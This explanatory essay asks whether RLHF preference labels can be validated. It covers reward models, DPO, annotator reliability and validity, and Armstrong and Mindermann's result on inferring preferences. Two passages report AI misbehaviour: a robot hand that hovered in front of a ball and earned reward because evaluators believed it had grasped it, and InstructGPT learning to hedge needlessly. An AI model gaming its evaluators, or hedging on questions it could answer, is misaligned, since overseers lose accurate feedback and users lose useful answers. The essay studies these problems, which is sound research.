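# Can human feedback for AI be validated when the annotators set the standard?

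## How human preference labels are collected and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. An annotator, someone the developer pays or asks to judge model outputs, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Developers gather thousands or even millions of these labels, fit a statistical model to them, and then adjust the language model until it writes the kind of answer annotators would probably pick.

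Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI then extended it to a broad range of written instructions to produce InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A current textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still teaches the same three stages as the standard pipeline: fine-tuning on example answers, fitting a model of the annotators' preferences, and optimising against that model. AI systems now do part of the comparing, but people are still involved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives crowd workers.

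Developers collect preference labels because many tasks have no answer key. A sum can be checked for correctness, and a program can be run against tests. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert says developers use preferences when no such check is available, such as when comparing two poems.

### One item, from prompt to trained model

The poems make a convenient item to follow. In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A, in rhymed couplets, has a fish in a small round bowl with an ocean growing in her heart. Poem B jokes about the three-second memory and looks forward to fresh flakes, or perhaps a castle. (In RLHF proper, both answers would usually come from the one model in training, sampled twice.)

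Before choosing, the annotator reads the developer's instructions, which determine much of what "better" means. The InstructGPT instructions defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task, in clear language and without rambling. They also ranked the criteria, putting helpfulness to the user first when annotators labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An answer could therefore be preferred in training and rejected in evaluation without anyone making a mistake. Outsiders can rarely check for such changes because, as Lambert notes, companies normally keep their labelling instructions private.

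The annotator then picks a poem, but the form limits what they can express. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, offered five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Anthropic's early scale had eight points and no middle, so annotators had to favor one side. Most developers then reduce the grades to a single bit, chosen or rejected, so a slight preference for poem A counts the same as a strong one. This can give unreliable labels too much weight. In the memory study, "slightly better" choices held up so poorly when people repeated the task that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

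In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) represent each comparison as a record (*x*, *y*₁, *y*₂, *Z*), where *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two answers, and *Z* is 1 if the annotator chose the first answer and 0 if not. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors produced such records for about 33,000 training prompts. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, because a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor.

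The next stage turns choices into numbers. A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, *r*. Developers usually link scores to choices with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives poem A a score of 1.35 and poem B a score of 0.50. The difference is 0.85, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.85), or about 70%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.35 and 100.50 would give the same prediction. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives the higher-scoring poem 88%.

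Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model had assigned to it. If the annotator chooses poem A, the penalty is 0.36. If the annotator chooses B, the penalty is 1.21, and the adjustment moves the two scores closer together. If this pair had many labels, with seven in ten for A, the total penalty would be lowest at a score difference of about 0.85. In practice the pair has one label, so the reward model estimates the odds from labels on similar pairs.

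The 70% can be read in two ways. Liu and colleagues treat it as the share of a population of annotators who prefer A. It could equally describe a single annotator who would choose A on seven days out of ten. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual simplification that each pair of answers has a fixed probability of going one way and that disagreement is noise around it. The formula treats a divided population and an inconsistent annotator the same way, and a single label per pair isn't enough to tell them apart either.

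In the last stage the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the model before this stage. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those the annotators saw.

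In this stage, InstructGPT was trained on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so a small bias in the earlier labels could spread to many answers that nobody had judged. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this had happened when InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. It answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed factors. The researchers had told annotators to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they thought the reward model had learned to favour hedging as a result.

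Annotators can be even further removed from the model being trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, commissioned no new labels for its RLHF stage. It used prompts from an old public preference dataset without the human labels, and all the scoring was done with a ready-made reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). It also considered instruction-following prompts unsuitable for this stage, because the reward model did not reliably detect whether an answer met complicated requirements.

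Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the same labels and skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the objective above has an exact solution, and that one can turn the solution around to express the reward through the language model itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt (this *Z* is a normalising sum, unrelated to the label), so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Substituting the remaining terms into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a penalty that applies directly to the language model. Training on each label then raises the probability of the chosen poem and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger effect where the model had the pair in the wrong order. DPO simplifies the engineering, but it depends just as much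 on the labels and on the same formula for how they arise.

### Two meanings of "gold standard"

A gold standard is a reference that people check other things against without checking the reference itself. In preference labelling, the term can mean either a reference used to check annotators' labels or the annotators' labels themselves.

Developers sometimes write reference answers and test annotators against them, counting any difference as the annotator's error. OpenAI's researchers flagged a set of texts for sensitive content and ranked a set of model answers, then measured how often candidates for the labelling job agreed with them. They applied a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes comparison with such designer-written labels as one of the two main ways of validating annotations, the other being agreement among the annotators.

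Developers also use the label set as a whole, in both training and evaluation. Liu and colleagues observe that developers often treat human preference data as a gold standard in training, and that even those who know the data contain mistakes tend not to take special steps to handle them. Developers also treat labels as the standard in evaluation. OpenAI graded its reward models on how well they predicted labels. The models were right 72.4% of the time for annotators whose labels were in the training data and 69.6% for other annotators. OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT mainly by how often annotators preferred its answers, and they preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

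Human choices are still used as the standard for rating AI judges. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) rates a DeepSeek model as a judge of chatbot answers by how often it makes the same choice as a human in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. The paper focuses on estimating this agreement rate from few human labels (about 1,970 for an interval seven percentage points wide) and takes the human choices as given. If the person picked poem A and the judge picked poem B, the disagreement lowers the judge's score, and no result could count against the person.

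The InstructGPT researchers used their own labels to choose annotators, then used the annotators' labels to judge which model was good. Most comparisons were labeled only once, so those labels couldn't be checked against a second one.

Calling a reference set "gold" does not guarantee much about its quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* graded other ways of producing labels against its own human-verified "gold" set. People working without AI tools matched that set 81% of the time on one group of tasks and 76% on the other. A language model guided by people, with suitable examples retrieved for each item, matched it 93% and 84% of the time. Unaided human labels were less accurate by this measure, yet many preference datasets use such labels as their standard.

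### Reliability, validity and faithful labels

Reliability is how far repeated measurements agree. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a direct test in which ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, compared with about 50% expected from random choice. The sample is small, but it gives some idea of how much one person's choices can change in three days.

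Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. To show that a label is valid, researchers need a criterion, which is an independent measure to compare it with. They must also decide what the label is meant to represent. Coyne distinguishes the developer's own view, some fact, and the preferences of a wider public. High reliability provides neither the criterion nor the decision. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a language model scored documents for how much concern they expressed about matters such as safety and rights. Five separate runs agreed almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.99. The paper notes that "consistency is not validity", since all five runs may have measured something other than concern.

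A label is faithful if the annotator considered the item carefully and honestly reported their judgment, even if that judgment is wrong.

Labels can be reliable and faithful but still measure the wrong thing, for example when an annotator misreads "helpful". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one person may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Suppose a user who has lost a job asks what to do, and the developer wants the answer that best helps the user act. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative will choose a page of benefit rules over a short plan for the week, and will make the same choice next month. Repeating the question will never expose the misreading, because the annotator's preference is real and stable.

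An honest annotator can also be fooled. For example, an annotator might carefully read two answers to a medical question, one correct and plain, the other fluent but based on an invented study, and believe the fluent one. The label then accurately records the annotator's belief, but that belief is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors to skip items that needed expertise they lacked. This is sensible, but it helps only when annotators recognize that they lack the expertise.

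A careless annotator, by contrast, can give a label that is correct but not faithful, for example by clicking on the left-hand answer without reading when that answer happens to be better. The correct label doesn't make the procedure valid, because the click had no connection with the quality of the answer. When one of two answers is better, random clicking picks it half the time. Liu and colleagues base their account of annotator quality on a person who labels some share of items in this way, and a single correct label is little evidence of how large that share is.

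Checking a preference label can therefore mean asking any of three questions:

- **Attention:** did the annotator consider the item with care?
- **Honesty:** did the annotator report what they actually judged?
- **Validity:** does the label measure what the developer wants to know?

A label is faithful when the annotator is both attentive and honest, but an annotator can be one without the other. An annotator may study both poems, prefer B, and still report A because they guess that the person checking the work would have picked A. If the instructions asked for the annotator's own preference, that label is attentive but dishonest. The 68.0% repeat rate alone does not show whether attention or honesty failed. Some participants may have rushed, some may have honestly changed their minds, and some pairs may have been so close that participants had no settled preference to report.

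## The argument that preference labels cannot be validated

Whether a label measures what the developer wants to know is harder to check than attention or honesty. A short argument even suggests that nobody can check it for preferences:

1. To validate a label, someone has to compare it with a criterion.
2. For preferences, human judgement defines the criterion.
3. So every comparison is with more human judgement, which needs validating in its turn.

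As Liu and colleagues point out, two careful annotators may legitimately prefer different answers, so a company that receives a surprising preference label can't be certain the annotator made a mistake.

It is reasonable to demand a criterion for judging whether preference labels are valid, but checking whether annotators paid attention doesn't require one. A developer doesn't need to know which of two long answers is better to find out that an annotator spent two seconds on them. The criterion can also be imperfect, as long as its errors differ from the annotator's. If an annotator and a checker both believe an invented medical study, their agreement is no evidence that the answer citing it is sound. A checker who looks up the study can expose the mistake, even if they get other things wrong.

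Human judgement defines the criterion for some items but not others. With the goldfish poems, there is probably nothing to get right beyond how readers respond, but whether a medical study exists doesn't depend on anyone's preference. Many prompts involve both kinds of question. In the job-loss example, an answer can get the benefit rules right or wrong, but whether the rules or a plan would serve the user better depends on what the user needs and values.

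"Human judgement" is also ambiguous. If it means whatever the annotator thinks at the moment of labelling, an honest label can't be wrong and there is nothing to validate. But it could also mean what people would think with more time or better information, and then a developer can look for evidence that an honest label is wrong. Under the second meaning, validation may be possible even if labels can only be compared with more human judgement, because some judgements deserve more trust than others, though it is difficult to say which ones and why.

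### Experts, results and majorities

Companies usually trust an expert to check the labels. A manager or senior annotator inspects a sample and counts how often they agree with the annotator. Suppose 70% of annotators would prefer poem A to poem B, and the expert also has a 70% chance of choosing poem A. A careful annotator will then match the expert 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while someone clicking at random will match 50% of the time. Because this gap is so small, the expert has to inspect a lot of labels to tell the careful annotator from the random one.

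Liu and colleagues calculated the smallest error that any test could achieve on four preference datasets, even when given the true preference probability for every pair. On three of the datasets, reducing the error to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 labels. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. For an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, weekly checks would mean having experts inspect a few hundred of them. A company that could afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to assess the experts.

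A second panel could check the first, but someone would then have to check the second. The regress stops only when the developer accepts somebody's judgement without a further check. This can be sensible if that person has a record on questions with known answers, as an accountant might on tax. Without such a record, checking the labels against that person's judgement measures only how well the two agree.

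Experts may not agree with each other either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI-written answers to mental health prompts on eight factors. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores have almost nothing in common. The correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well under the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum acceptable level. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm.

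The three psychiatrists differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. Their disagreement therefore doesn't seem to come from carelessness. Three raters are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would divide, but their ratings do show that training and a common rubric don't guarantee a common standard. A developer who wanted to use an expert's ratings as the criterion would have to choose between these approaches.

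Another way to validate labels is to test the model trained on them, since good labels should produce a good model. But a disappointing score doesn't show whose labels were at fault, because developers pool labels from many annotators, often add AI-generated data, and evaluate the finished model on dozens of measures. For this reason, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, consider it infeasible to judge a language-model annotator this way.

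Researchers have made progress on the technical part of attribution. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how a reward model's error on a separate validation set would change if one training label counted for slightly more. To test the method, they flipped 6.56% of 15,000 labels to favour longer answers. The method detected the flipped labels better than every alternative they tried, including asking GPT-4o. They also used it on the original data, where human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong.

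But the method needs a validation set, and the people who choose what goes into it decide what counts as a bad result. Only then can the influence calculation trace a bad result to a label. To detect length bias, Min and colleagues assembled 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. A validation set that favoured thorough answers could have flagged different labels.

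The same applies to whole datasets. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) divides the credit for a model's performance among nine sources of preference data. Three reward models scored the performance, and their scores gave broadly similar results on which sources helped. One of the three, Skywork-Reward-V2, was itself trained on preference labels, so the scores still rely on human preferences as the standard.

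Common performance measures can also miss bad labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted labels and trained reward models of various sizes on them. The reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of the labels were corrupt, but pairwise accuracy, the standard test of whether a reward model ranks two answers correctly, hardly changed.

The remaining option is to treat the majority as right. There is a good argument for this when a question has a correct answer and annotators make independent mistakes. If three annotators each have a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78% of the time. But majority voting can also amplify a shared mistake. If each annotator has a 70% chance of choosing the longer answer merely because it looks thorough, the majority chooses it 78% of the time.

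The majority verdict also depends on which annotators are included. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Someone therefore has to decide whose votes count before taking a majority. Averaging raises a further problem when people disagree on principle. If one psychiatrist rates an answer 5 and another rates it 1, the average is 3, which neither would defend.

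### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

A formal version of the argument doesn't depend on the shortcomings of any particular check. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer could work out what people want from what they do, given that people make mistakes.

They represent a person with two parts. The reward function, *R*, assigns a value to each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns those values into behaviour, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and errors. The resulting behaviour is a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

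$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees the policy π and wants to recover the reward function *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the easiest case, in which the observer already knows the whole policy and further observation would add nothing. The observer still can't recover *R*, because for any behaviour and any reward function there is some planner that connects them. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

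Take a person who orders tea every morning. At least three decompositions fit:

- **Rational:** the person values tea and picks what they value most. Formally, the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- **Anti-rational:** the person dislikes tea and reliably picks what they value least. Both the reward function and the planner have a minus sign in front of them, and the two signs cancel.
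- **Indifferent:** the person values nothing. The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner produces an order for tea regardless.

The last two sound absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't rule them out by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when many theories fit the same data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a description of something.

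If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function reproduces it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three decompositions above can be built from the behaviour with a few extra instructions, so none is much more complex than the behaviour. All three are therefore at or near the minimum complexity, and simplicity cannot separate the rational reading from the other two.

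A realistic account of a person would probably be longer, because it would have to specify which biases the person has and how strong each one is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of a social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But reversing both the values and the planner in the true account produces another account that is almost exactly as simple. An observer who relied on simplicity alone would therefore have no reason to choose between what a person wants and its opposite.

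The proof depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true account is a single character. The paper argues that realistic accounts are more complex but doesn't prove it. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. Penalising slow programs leaves the problem in place. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three decompositions above, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as one in which a person is indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

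### Applying the theorem to labels

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about behaviour in general, so what the theorem implies for preference labels is an application of their work and not a result they report. Suppose annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and 70% choose the longer one. Let *d* be the real difference in reward between the longer answer and the shorter one, and let *b* be a bias towards length that has nothing to do with quality. Adding the bias to the Bradley–Terry formula gives:

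$$P(\text{longer chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d + b)}}$$

The labels determine only the sum of *d* and *b*, which has to be about 0.85.

| Explanation | Real difference, *d* | Length bias, *b* | Share choosing the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer answer is better | 0.85 | 0 | 70% |
| The answers are equally good | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| The shorter answer is better | −0.85 | 1.70 | 70% |

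An anti-rational annotator, who tends to pick the worse answer, would fit equally well if the shorter answer were better by 0.85. A million more labels on this pair would make the 70% estimate very precise, but they would give no evidence for one row of the table over another.

A standard reward model leaves out *b* and so adopts the top row. This is easy to overlook because the model fits the data so well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares two fields that infer preferences from behaviour, gives a "trivial estimator" that fits any observed behaviour perfectly. It sets the reward of each option to the logarithm of the probability that people choose it. Here log 0.7 − log 0.3 is 0.85, the same difference that the reward model would learn. Since such a fit is possible for any behaviour, it is no evidence that the score measures value.

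A developer might try to separate the two quantities by collecting pairs of answers with many different lengths. The developer could then estimate how much each extra hundred words raises an answer's chance of being chosen, with other features held fixed. That would isolate the effect of length, but it would not show whether the effect is an error, since annotators may like longer answers because the extra words usually contain useful detail.

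All the rows predict the same labels, but the choice between them matters for training because each implies that a different model is best. If the top row is right, training towards longer answers gives people more of what they value. If the middle row is right, it gives them more to read for no benefit. If the bottom row is right, it makes the answers worse.

### What annotators believe about the model

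Labels can also depend on what annotators think the model is capable of, which the labels don't record. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) illustrates this with a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but an annotator who expects the trained car to make mistakes has good reason to prefer the long one, even if the car in the video drove along the cliff without trouble.

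An experiment tested the idea with videos of simulated driving. One group of participants first watched the car drive well, a second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared the same kind of pairs, in which both cars drove legally but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Those who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious driving than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015).

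The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Neither group that saw a video differed significantly from the group that saw none. The researchers analysed only 138 of the 259 participants, 46 in each group, and only answers given with extremely high confidence. The study is decent evidence that beliefs about a model can shift preferences, but little evidence of how large the shift would be for written answers.

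Such beliefs make the decomposition harder, because annotators with the same values who take the same care can give opposite labels. They also affect training. Dandekar and colleagues trained agents in a simulated grid with cliffs, using labels from artificial annotators who held different beliefs about how often the agent acted at random. When the agent acted at random half the time, its average score was −8.45 with labels from annotators who believed it never did, and −7.36 with labels from annotators who knew the true rate. Accurate beliefs gave the best results at most settings, but not all.

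They advise showing annotators representative samples of what the current model does. They warn that a developer could use the same method to manipulate labels, for example by hiding the model's failures. A change in labels after such a demonstration is an improvement only if the demonstration was fair.

Annotators can also be wrong about what the model did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered in front of the ball, and evaluators watching on video rewarded it because they thought it had grasped the ball. Someone who knew what the evaluators believed could interpret their approval as approval of grasping, not hovering.

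Lang and Forré prove that this kind of correction can recover a person's values if the researcher knows how the person's beliefs arise and if those beliefs vary enough. Suppose an annotator values accuracy and detail, but every answer that looks more detailed also looks more accurate to the same degree. The researcher can then learn only the combined value of the two from the annotator's scores. Adding an answer that looks detailed but inaccurate lets the researcher separate them. However, the researcher must get the model of the annotator's beliefs from another source. Lang and Forré suggest building one from a large AI model but have not tested this.

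### Which assumptions restore the inference

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. They point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Since observation alone can't produce those judgements, people must share normative assumptions, the paper's term for assumptions about what someone is likely to value and what counts as a mistake. A developer can add some of these to the data and infer the rest.

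The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people tend to choose what they value more and that their errors are random. On that assumption, a 70% preference rate means a difference in value of 0.85. Developers who adopt the formula also adopt this assumption, often without saying so. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong, because many human errors are systematic. A bias toward longer responses, for example, consistently shifts choices in the same direction, and the formula counts that shift as a difference in value.

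A more modest assumption is that padding is worthless to the reader. A developer could lengthen some answers with sentences that only repeat their content, then ask annotators to compare each padded answer with the original. If they chose the padded version 55% of the time, the length bias would be about 0.20. For an ordinary pair with the same difference in length, that would leave 0.65 of the 0.85 as a real difference. If they chose the padded version 70% of the time, no real difference would be left. The calculation also assumes that annotators are as biased on ordinary pairs as on padded ones.

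*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes the general approach, in which researchers watch people perform tasks with known rewards, estimate how they tend to err, and apply that estimate to other tasks. In one example, researchers judged people's skill at a driving task by assuming that hitting obstacles is bad. Whoever chooses the tasks supplies such assumptions, though few people would dispute this one.

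Developers can also vary how much they trust each label. Reward models often have a rationality parameter, which sets how strongly a choice counts as evidence of value. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects to setting this parameter for a whole type of situation, because that also discounts the annotators who avoided the bias. Developers can instead adjust it for each response, but someone still has to supply a standard for recognising a biased choice.

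Experiments can reduce the need for assumptions but not remove it. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users who repeatedly choose among options and learn from success and failure. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and a user notices every success but mistakes one failure in five for a success. This user will behave exactly like one who sees every outcome correctly and whose option succeeds 60% of the time. Classifiers given only the users' choices told the two kinds of user apart with 50% accuracy, no better than chance.

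They then made an option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave up on it, while users with confirmation bias, who discount bad news about an option they already favour, kept choosing it. In the simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell the two groups apart reliably. But the same test can fail for users with a fixed misperception, such as those who overlook some successes but see every failure correctly, so experimenters have to assume the right kind of bias before they can detect it.

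How someone reaches a decision can provide evidence about their preferences that the decision itself doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls a bet by Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want the money, or she may like Bob and want him to win. She was after the money if she judged from her cards that she would probably win, and was letting Bob win if she judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. An observer still needs further assumptions about what the steps in her reasoning mean to interpret it correctly.

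The original argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its stated one, which is that labels can't be their own criterion and no quantity of them will separate values from errors. A developer who states what counts as an error can still test labels against that statement, and other people can dispute the statement. Some statements, such as that padding is worthless, will be easy to accept, but others won't. For example, if annotators prefer a reassuring answer about a medical symptom to an equally accurate blunt one, a developer could treat the reassurance as part of a good answer or as a bias to remove, and the labels would be the same either way.

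## Whose judgement the labels are meant to record

The argument against validation rests on the assumption that human judgement defines the criterion for preferences, but it doesn't specify whose judgement. Coyne distinguishes three roles annotators can play. In *extension*, they apply the judgement of the designers, the people who build the training process, to cases the designers have no time to settle. In *evidence*, they supply information about something outside the company, either a fact or the opinion of a community. In *authority*, they decide how the model should behave, as representatives of the public.

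### One joke, four questions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a senator who keeps changing parties, and the chatbot replies that the senator has never sold votes, only rented them out. An annotator marks the joke as harmful. The three roles give four ways to read that label, because the evidence role can concern either facts or opinions.

| Role | Question behind the label | What would make "harmful" wrong |
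|---|---|---|
| Extension | Would the designers call the joke harmful? | The designers would allow it |
| Evidence about a fact | Does the joke do harm? | Nobody is worse off, and readers don't come to believe the senator takes bribes |
| Evidence about opinion | Does the community find it harmful? | Most people would say no, if the annotator's task was to predict their view |
| Authority | Should the model be allowed to tell it? | Nothing about the joke itself, only a fault in how the panel was chosen or did its work |

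Extension is the easiest role to check, because the designers' reference answers are the right standard. In Coyne's account, the designers have no reason to defer to an annotator who disagrees with them. Agreement between annotators is also informative, since they all have the same target. It also makes sense to hire people who think like the designers.

The designers may not have a single view, though. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) measured annotators' accuracy by how often they agreed with the researchers, which was about 73% of the time. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the researchers on that project agreed with one another just as often (73%, give or take four points). Some of the disagreement was noise, since taking the most common choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But Coyne's assumption that the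 designers' preferences are fairly uniform looks optimistic, even for summaries.

If the label is evidence about a fact, the designers' answers deserve special weight only if the designers know more than the annotators. A researcher could show the joke to some readers and not to others, then ask both groups whether the senator takes bribes. The result might show that the annotator and the designers were both wrong. Agreement between annotators is some evidence about the fact, as long as they don't share a mistake.

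When annotators give their own opinions, even honest ones can disagree. If 40% of a community finds the joke harmful, two honest members picked at random will agree only 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), and the designers' opinion is irrelevant. Coyne advises against both checks in this role and recommends training on the 40% figure instead of the majority verdict. This is good advice when annotators speak for themselves. However, one of Coyne's sample questions for the role is whether the community would find an answer offensive, which requires a prediction. Annotators answering that question are all predicting the same thing, so agreement between them is informative, and their answers could be checked against a survey.

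In the authority role, the annotators make a decision, much like a legislature voting. Coyne again rejects both checks. A developer can still check how it chose the panel, whether the members understood how it would use their votes, and whether it followed the result. Coyne accepts that a lone annotator has no such authority. A group can acquire it if the members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to be bound by their decision. The group's verdict must also be a reasonable view of harm, so a panel that banned the senator joke for being a pun would have exceeded its authority.

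### Two early pipelines

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT partly to their own preferences as researchers, because they wrote the annotators' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Coyne classifies this as extension. Two parts of the screening fit that reading. The researchers set a soft cutoff of 75% for candidates' agreement with them, and they graded candidates' own answers to delicate prompts, looking for an average of at least six out of seven.

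The senator joke would have counted as sensitive in the screening test, because the researchers' definition covered anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, including political material. A candidate could pass that part by recognising the joke as political, whatever they thought of it. The ranking part came closer to selecting candidates for their values, because they had to agree with the researchers about which answers were better.

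The screening may not have given annotators a shared standard. Those who passed it agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group hired without screening agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures give no sign that screening increased agreement, but the comparison wasn't controlled, so they don't show that screening reduced it either.

The researchers also gave annotators more than one target. They asked annotators to infer what the user wanted, and acknowledged that someone who saw only the prompt could get this wrong. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, they asked for the annotator's own preference, in the form of which answer he or she would rather receive from a customer assistant. To compare harms, annotators had to consider the "end user", described in the instructions as the people most affected in the real world. For the joke, that could mean either the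 person who asked for it or the senator.

When instructions leave the role unclear, some annotators will try to match the designers and others will follow their own standards. Coyne calls this problem fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why annotators often disagree, but offers no test of the idea. OpenAI's experience with one question gives it some support. OpenAI originally asked annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. The researchers replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The senator joke probably doesn't denigrate a protected class, but it might be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Narrower questions are easier to answer consistently, but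 someone still has to decide whether they cover the harms that matter.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not filter them by agreement. They looked at the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge answers well, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

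Coyne reads this as the evidence role. When Bai and colleagues later compared the workers' labels with their own, they found about 63% agreement, which they called poor. If the workers' job was to extend the researchers' judgement, more than a third of the labels were wrong. If their job was to provide independent evidence, the researchers were another source of opinion, and the 63% agreement can't be used to tell who was mistaken.

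The workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, which was clearly a mistake. The researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful", but hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking. These labels may be honest reports of which answer a worker liked, but they are poor evidence about which answer was accurate. The data would also be weak evidence about what the public considers harmful, since a few dozen workers, let alone 20, are a very small sample of the public.

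### What developers disclose now

OpenAI has recently published much more about the standard its models should meet than about the people who label their answers. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes the Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from across the company approve the final version. The essay doesn't explain how OpenAI selects annotators or checks their work.

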